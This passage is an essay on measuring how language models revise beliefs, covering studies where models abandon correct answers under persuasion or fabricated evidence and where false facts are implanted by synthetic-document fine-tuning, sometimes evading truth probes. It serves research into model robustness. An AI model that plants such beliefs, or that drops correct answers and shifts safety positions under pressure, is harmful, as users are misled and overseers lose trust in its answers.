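One could object that a language model doesn't believe anything about the Tesbrok fence. It produces text that fits its prompt, and a different prompt would get different text. On this view, "belief updating" is just answering questions about a document.

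Some of the evidence supports the objection. If a model had a single belief about a coin, different ways of asking should reveal the same belief. Li and colleagues compared a model's stated estimate with the probability it gave to heads as the next item in the sequence. After 64 written-out tosses, Llama-3.1-8B's next-item probability followed the record fairly closely, while its stated estimate hardly moved. When the prompt stated the coin's rate in words, the estimate followed it and the next-item probability did not, so there is no good way to choose one of them as the model's belief.

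The split was smaller in larger models, and Smolin and Wilder could predict most answers of highly capable models from a single degree of belief. So the objection is stronger against small models. It is also stronger when the claim concerns the model's own situation, such as whether it is really deployed. Sutradhar and Roger decline to speak of belief in those cases, because the model could behave the same way by going along with the prompt.

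A test can avoid most of the dispute by reporting two results separately. One is the conditional answer, the probability the model gives when the question refers to the records. For example, the tester asks how likely it is, given the rules and the survey log, that the Tesbrok fence meets the sighting rule. The evidence weight comes from these answers, and playing along distorts it little, because a model that treats the fences as part of a story still has to combine a 50 percent prior with an 80 percent reliable reading to arrive at 20 percent.

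The other is unprompted use, in which the tester sets a task that depends on the claim without mentioning it or the log. For example, the model might have to choose a fence for mounting a signal that North Station can rely on, with the sighting rule as one of several requirements. The tester counts how often the model picks the fence that the evidence supports, and separately records whether it cites the log as its source.

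What a model says when asked about a statement can differ a great deal from how it uses the statement unprompted. A model might answer 20 percent almost every time someone asks about the log, yet choose the Tesbrok fence for the signal half of the time. It would judge documents reliably when asked about them but plan poorly, and a single score for belief would hide the difference. Unprompted use still doesn't prove belief in any deeper sense, because the records remain in the context and a model can act as if it accepts them without believing them. But it does show whether the evidence affects what the model does when nobody points to it, which matters to a user who has pasted in a notice about a closed bridge.

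## Testing how a model revises what it already believes

The Tesbrok claim starts at 50 percent, where the prior log-odds are zero, so it can't show how a model treats a belief it already holds. A model that keeps only 40 percent of its prior log-odds answers 20 percent after one contrary reading, just as a Bayesian would. If both start at 90 percent, the same reading should take the Bayesian to 69 percent and the other model to 38 percent.

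Researchers can test how a model revises entrenched beliefs by challenging true facts it knows, by training a false belief into it and then correcting that belief, or by comparing claims it initially believes to varying degrees. In each case they are studying the model's prior knowledge, so they have to measure it for each claim.

### Challenging true facts

The simplest design is to take a question that the model answers correctly and add text that favors a wrong answer. If the model then changes its answer, a return to its trained prior can't explain the change.

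The tester has to measure the model's belief before showing it the text. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model read wrong contexts for questions they could answer correctly without any context. Although the prompt let them use their own knowledge, the Qwen model was right only 8.2 percent of the time and the Llama model 12.0 percent. Those answers alone would suggest that the models had never known the facts.

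#### Perfect answers that give way

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; not the group that made BeliefTrack) started with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading context reduced the model's accuracy on these questions from 100 to 33.8 percent. In one example, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when told that six other AI agents had given that name.

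A model can answer a question correctly thirty times without being certain of the answer. A question it gets right 95 percent of the time has a 21 percent chance of passing this screen, so the 995 questions may include beliefs of quite different strengths, all recorded as 100 percent.

To tell them apart, Xu and colleagues also asked about related facts, such as other parts of Viana's career. Their Neighbor-Consistency Belief score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its m neighbors:

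score = p(main) × [p(neighbor 1) × … × p(neighbor m)]^(1/m)

If the model always answers the main question and three of four neighbors correctly, but gets the fourth right only 10 percent of the time, the score is 0.56. An ordinary average of the neighbors would give 0.78. The geometric mean drops sharply when the model does poorly on even one neighbor, and the score is zero if the model never gets that neighbor right.

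The researchers tested four models on questions they had answered perfectly or almost perfectly, this time with only one misleading peer. Accuracy fell by 22.6 to 28.8 percent on the 35 percent of questions with the lowest scores for related knowledge, and by 11.3 to 18.7 percent on the 35 percent with the highest. Related knowledge therefore predicted which answers the models would keep, but it may not be the reason they kept them, because a model has probably also read more about subjects whose related facts it knows.

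These drops are much smaller than the one in the first experiment, so the 33.8 percent figure depends as much on the strength of the interference as on the model. Accuracy also depended on how the model answered. On its lowest-scoring questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct was right 70.8 percent of the time with one misleading peer, and 83.5 percent when given a second prompt to reconsider. When the misleading text came from a document or post instead, step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 59.3 percent.

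It is harder to say how far accuracy should have fallen. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the model is 95 percent sure of one, and six independent peers choose the other. If each peer is right 60 percent of the time, the model should still be 63 percent sure of its answer. If each is right 70 percent of the time, the model's confidence should fall to 11 percent, and it should switch answers. If the prompt doesn't state the peers' reliability, the test can show that the model changes its answer easily, but not that it was wrong to do so.

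A tester can fix this by attributing the wrong answer to a witness of stated reliability. If a model assigns a fact a probability of 97 percent, and a clerk who is right 80 percent of the time contradicts it, the probability should fall to 89 percent. The calculation is the same as in the fence example, but the prior now comes from the model's weights.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models that started with one supporting and one opposing document changed their answers much less often than models that started from memory alone. The tester should therefore keep these two starting points separate.

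#### Confidence under persuasion

Testing a belief after each round of persuasion shows when it starts to weaken, which a before-and-after comparison doesn't. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* put six models through up to four rounds of persuasion on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech. After each round, it asked the question again in a separate prompt and left the answer out of the conversation.

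The study scored robustness as 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. With ordinary persuasive messages, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0 on general facts and 42.9 on medical questions, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 45.3 and 12.7. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, made 82.5 percent of its changes in the first round.

In a second set of runs, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Confidence fell gradually from an average of 4.2 before a model changed its answer, and stayed high when the model kept it. Lower starting confidence predicted an earlier change, which is a good reason to treat each item's prior as part of the result.

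However, the study kept questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95 percent confidence and gave the same set to all six models, regardless of each model's own prior. Some of the poor results on medicine may therefore come from weaker initial beliefs rather than a greater tendency to abandon strong ones.

The robustness score can also overstate how stable a model's beliefs are, because it divides by all questions, including those the model got wrong at the start. A model that first answered 60 percent of the questions correctly and then abandoned every correct answer would still score 40, but dividing by only the questions it first answered correctly would give zero.

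#### Evidence that is credible but false

Persuasive messages often contain little evidence, but Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested seven models on false claims backed by fabricated evidence that was hard to refute. Domain experts judged 89.5 percent of this evidence credible. Average belief in the claims rose by 93.0 percent across the models.

These are GPT-5's average scores, where 1 means strong disbelief and 5 means strong belief:

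| Claim | Without evidence | With fabricated evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reject | 1.19 | 2.86 | +1.67 |
| Medium | 1.70 | 3.65 | +1.95 |
| Hard to reject | 1.94 | 3.91 | +1.97 |

Whether stronger disbelief seems to have protected the model depends on the scale. The easy claims moved least in rating points but most in log-odds. If we treat 1 as 0 percent and 5 as 100 percent, the log-odds rose by about 2.9 for the easy claims and 2.2 for the other two groups. That conversion is crude, because a rating is not a probability and these are averages over many claims. Still, it shows why a tester shouldn't compare raw changes from different starting points.

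A large rise does not prove bad updating either. If a report would convince a careful expert, a model that cannot check it should take it seriously, even if the report later proves false. Wan and colleagues found that warning a model about the likely intent behind the evidence reduced the shift. A Bayesian would also shift less after such a warning, because evidence that someone made up to persuade is weaker.

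The experiment does show that models can be vulnerable even when they reject the bare claim. The changes also affected their advice, replacing a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one in 29 percent of cases.

#### Opinions that move with context

Some entrenched beliefs, such as the moral and political positions that Geng and colleagues studied, have no agreed right answer. GPT-5 changed its stated position on moral and safety questions in 72.7 percent of cases when another model used persuasion techniques on it, compared with 54.7 percent in the debates described earlier.

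Models changed their stated positions much less after doing their own web research than after reading long texts. GPT-5 changed its position on 1.7 percent of political questions after research and on 13.5 percent after reading. It chose a different action in about 10 percent of cases in both settings, so testing only stated positions would have missed most of the effect of research.

In longer conversations with a persuader, most of the change in stated positions came early, while the change in actions kept growing. A tester who stops after two rounds could therefore record most of the change in stated positions but miss much of the change in actions.

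These experiments measure how much a model's views change, but the questions provide no standard for how much they should change. A model that changes its view of a moral dilemma after hearing a good argument may be reasoning well. A tester could add a control conversation of the same length on an unrelated subject to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the conversation's length.

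### Implanting a belief and then correcting it

The tester rarely knows what a model read about a real fact in training. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on generated documents, gives more control. The tester uses it to implant a false claim and later supplies a correction in the prompt, knowing both the truth and which documents produced the belief. Writing a false belief into the system prompt, as Carro and colleagues did with their debate judges, doesn't change the model's weights.

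#### How deep implanted beliefs go

*Believe It or Not* compared this kind of training with prompting and with direct edits to the weights. It implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, and the study used the most convincing one.

The study looked at three aspects of depth:

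- **Generality:** whether the model uses the belief in tasks that don't mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven.
- **Robustness:** whether the belief survives self-scrutiny and argument.
- **Internal representation:** whether the model's activations for the false claim resemble those for facts it learned normally.

Prompted and trained models both used most of the false facts in related tasks, whereas direct editing mostly failed. But when the models were told to answer from common sense and first principles, the prompted ones often returned to the truth, while the trained ones mostly kept the false belief. The same happened when Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the belief for four turns.

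Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens also had little effect on six beliefs implanted in Qwen3-32B. The reasoning sometimes included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still ended with 450°F.

The least plausible beliefs were brittle. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A tester who tried only one of these tasks would have judged the implant a clear success or a clear failure, depending on the task.

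#### Corrections in training and in context

Training a model on documents that label an implanted belief false may not easily correct it. In 2026, researchers tested a similar approach with six invented claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. They added detailed warnings before and after each document, saying that its content was fabricated, and then trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on them.

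| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents that treat the claim as true | 92.4% |
| Training on the same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also give the true facts | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The researchers call this effect negation neglect. The 92.4, 88.6 and 39.9 percent figures all come from training, so they don't measure how a model responds to a correction in its prompt. The 15.3 percent figure comes from a model that was given the text in context but didn't believe the claims beforehand. It shows that the model mostly heeded the warnings while reading, but doesn't show whether warnings can undo an implanted belief.

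The wording of the denial strongly affected belief after training. When each sentence denied the claim directly, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief was 0 percent for one claim and 7 percent for another. Corrections of the Great Wall myth usually take this direct form, which may help explain why models learn them well.

The 7 percent figure came from the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, works as a dentist. After training on denials, the model rejected the claim in open-ended answers but still tended to fill a blank with "dentist". When the researchers excluded words related to dentistry from the training signal, the rate fell to 1.6 percent. Repeated denial had associated the name with the job, so answers on a fill-in-the-blank test could reflect that association rather than a belief.

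To measure in-context updating, the tester should therefore implant the belief with documents that plainly support it and save every correction for the prompt.

#### A correction of known strength

The debate in *Believe It or Not* measured how well the model's beliefs held up against arguments of unknown strength. Sutradhar and Roger's test, in which a simulated user said that authoritative sources contradicted the model, had a similar limitation. Testing whether a model gives a correction too little weight requires evidence with a known likelihood ratio.

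The fence example can provide this. Suppose the tester trains a model on invented survey reports that the Tesbrok fence meets the sighting rule, and the model then gives the claim a 90 percent probability before seeing any evidence in the prompt. The prompt explains that the gauge is right 80 percent of the time but leaves out the coin toss, because mentioning it would imply a prior of 50 percent. After one contrary reading, the model should answer 69 percent.

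The tester gives the same reading to an untrained copy of the model, with a prompt that states the 90 percent prior. The trained model's probability might fall only to 85 percent, an evidence weight of 0.33, while the untrained copy's falls to 70 percent, a weight of 0.97. The untrained copy's result would show that the model can do the calculation, so the trained model's result would suggest that it treats a belief in its weights differently from a prior in its prompt.

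The implanted belief must not be too strong, because a model that answers 100 percent gives the tester no usable prior. In *Believe It or Not*, false beliefs typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 training documents. A tester could save copies of the model during training and use one whose answers are still in a measurable range.

### Whether an implanted belief behaves like a learned one

Results from tests on implanted beliefs apply to ordinary beliefs only if the two kinds behave alike. There is fairly good evidence that they do when the implanted claims are plausible. These beliefs affected how models did related tasks and persisted when challenged with arguments, and classifiers trained to recognize true statements from a model's activations labeled them as true.

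*Believe It or Not* also ran a stricter test. It implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then trained classifiers to tell true from false and tested each one on a subject left out of its training. The classifiers identified most of the implanted falsehoods. But they could not distinguish the implanted belief from ordinary knowledge for any event dated after the model's knowledge cutoff, or for three of five false versions of earlier events.

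A successful classifier doesn't prove disbelief, because it may be detecting something else about the documents. One classifier relied partly on features related to how normal a text seemed, and the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

The difference is clearer for implausible claims. Models firmly hold many surprising beliefs that are true, but under scrutiny they tend to abandon implanted beliefs that contradict basic knowledge. In one informal run, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that a magnitude 9 earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The model often recalled the event in its reasoning and then dismissed it as fiction, for instance as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The researchers later suspected that the training had been too weak.

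The training can also change more than the chosen belief. Nutter and colleagues found that it made a model more willing to accept unrelated invented names as real, and Sutradhar and Roger saw the same effect in models trained on a single fact. Without precautions, models trained this way also bring up the implanted fact when asked loosely related questions. *Believe It or Not* reduced this by mixing ordinary web text into the training data and starting each synthetic document with a special marker.

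These side effects can distort a test of correction. A model that has become more credulous in general might accept the correction too easily, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the implanted belief was shallow. The tester can estimate how much of the response comes from the training itself by comparing the model with a second one trained on the same number of documents about an unrelated claim.

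There is also a circularity problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether an implant worked takes the same methods as checking any other belief, and raises the same doubts about whether the model is role-playing and whether its answers depend on context. The tester knows what the documents said but still has to infer whether the model believes it.

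I would therefore trust implanted beliefs most as stand-ins for plausible mistakes, such as a wrong date or a false report of a minor event. They are less suited to studying how a model might give up a central belief about the world, because the new claim has to compete with everything else the model learned. Unfortunately, central beliefs are the most interesting ones for studying entrenchment.

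### Grading claims by their prior

The third design uses claims across the whole range of priors and fits one curve to the results. *ClashEval* (2024) reported a coarse version with two groups. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o switched to the context's wrong answer 60.8 percent of the time, compared with 31.3 percent for Claude Opus. When only the context was right, both models followed it about 90 percent of the time. Claude Opus kept more of its correct answers without rejecting more of the correct contexts.

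A finer grading measures each claim's prior log-odds, presents evidence of the same strength every time, and fits a line:

final log-odds = b × prior log-odds + evidence term

A Bayesian has b = 1. The table shows what two models would answer after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, if both used the correct evidence term, ln(1/4).

| Prior | Answer with b = 1 | Answer with b = 0.4 | Apparent evidence weight with b = 0.4 |
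|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 9% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 10% | 15% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 37% | 26% | 1.37 |
| 90% | 69% | 38% | 1.95 |

The second model follows the same rule throughout, but it appears to update too little when its prior is 10 percent, the right amount at 50 percent and too much at 90 percent. Testing it at only one prior would therefore give a misleading result.

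Kawada and Kellis used this design for the arithmetic results mentioned earlier, where b was between 0.20 and 0.65. They calculated the probability of each possible answer before showing the model a proposal. They then compared several wrong answers to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems couldn't produce the slope. The relation was close to a straight line, and the slope was between 0.13 and 0.69 in 51 further combinations of model and subject, including word problems, logic and physics.

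All nine models also gave their earlier preference less weight when a tool supplied the proposed answer than when a user suggested it. The slope was 0.00 to 0.44 for the tool and 0.30 to 0.85 for the user. Gemma-4-E4B had a slope of zero for the tool, so its earlier preference had no effect on the final odds.

Existing mistakes were especially easy to reinforce. Gemma-4-31B accepted a proposed wrong answer 65.4 percent of the time when that answer was already its most common mistake, but accepted comparable wrong answers 6.4 percent of the time. A tester who ignores what the model already believed might attribute that difference to the wording or the source.

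Discounting could also explain falling confidence in a true fact. If b is 0.4 at every turn and the text has no effect as evidence, a belief held at 90 percent falls to 71, 59 and then 54 percent. The curve resembles gradual persuasion, but it approaches 50 percent and never crosses it. A fall below 50 percent must have another cause, such as the proposed answer itself.

Plausibility also affects how well training implants a false fact. *Believe It or Not* fitted a curve to predict this for 24 false facts from the probability that the untrained model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. The curve explained about 60 percent of the variation on most measures. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were worse predictors. This suggests that testers should measure priors from a model's answers to questions about the claim rather than from its plausibility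 ratings, although the result concerns training and doesn't show how evidence in a prompt changes a belief.

#### Errors that flatten the line

Noise in the measured prior can make a model that updates correctly appear to underweight its prior. If random error accounts for a fifth of the variance in the measured priors, a perfect Bayesian will show a slope of 0.8 instead of 1. Measuring each prior twice, in separate sets of calls, lets the tester estimate the error and correct for it.

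Claims that a model rates at 95 percent in the first set of measurements will, on average, score somewhat lower in the second, even if nothing has changed. Using the first set to choose the claims and the second to fit the line also keeps this drop from being mistaken for a response to the evidence.

Claims with different priors may differ in other ways too. The facts a model holds most firmly are often about famous subjects, and Jeripity Venkata found that models kept their answers about such subjects more often. Testing several claims at each level of confidence, some about famous subjects and some about obscure ones, makes it easier to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of fame. The evidence should have the same form each time, such as a report from a witness who is right 80 percent of the time.

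### Choosing a design

The designs differ most in what they require. Anyone with access to a model can challenge true facts. Implanting a belief requires permission to train the model and, in most studies, a new training run for every claim. Generating 40,000 documents about one fact with Claude Haiku 3.5 cost about $80 in *Believe It or Not*, not including training. A graded test needs no training, but it needs many claims and repeated measurements of each prior.

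| Design | Main cost | Realism | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge true facts | Finding facts the model knows | High, since users often supply wrong information | How easily correct answers give way |
| Implant and correct | Documents and training for each belief | Best for plausible claims | How a belief of known origin responds to correction |
| Grade claims by prior | Many claims and repeated measurements | Depends on the claims | How the response changes with the strength of the belief |

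For a commercial model that outsiders can't train, a good compromise is to choose real facts in which the model has 60 to 95 percent confidence and have the same witness, who is right 80 percent of the time, contradict each one. By Bayes' rule, confidence of 60 percent should fall to 27 percent, and confidence of 95 percent should fall to 83 percent. If the model's confidence falls to about 27 percent in both cases, its new answer reflects the witness's reliability but not its own earlier confidence.
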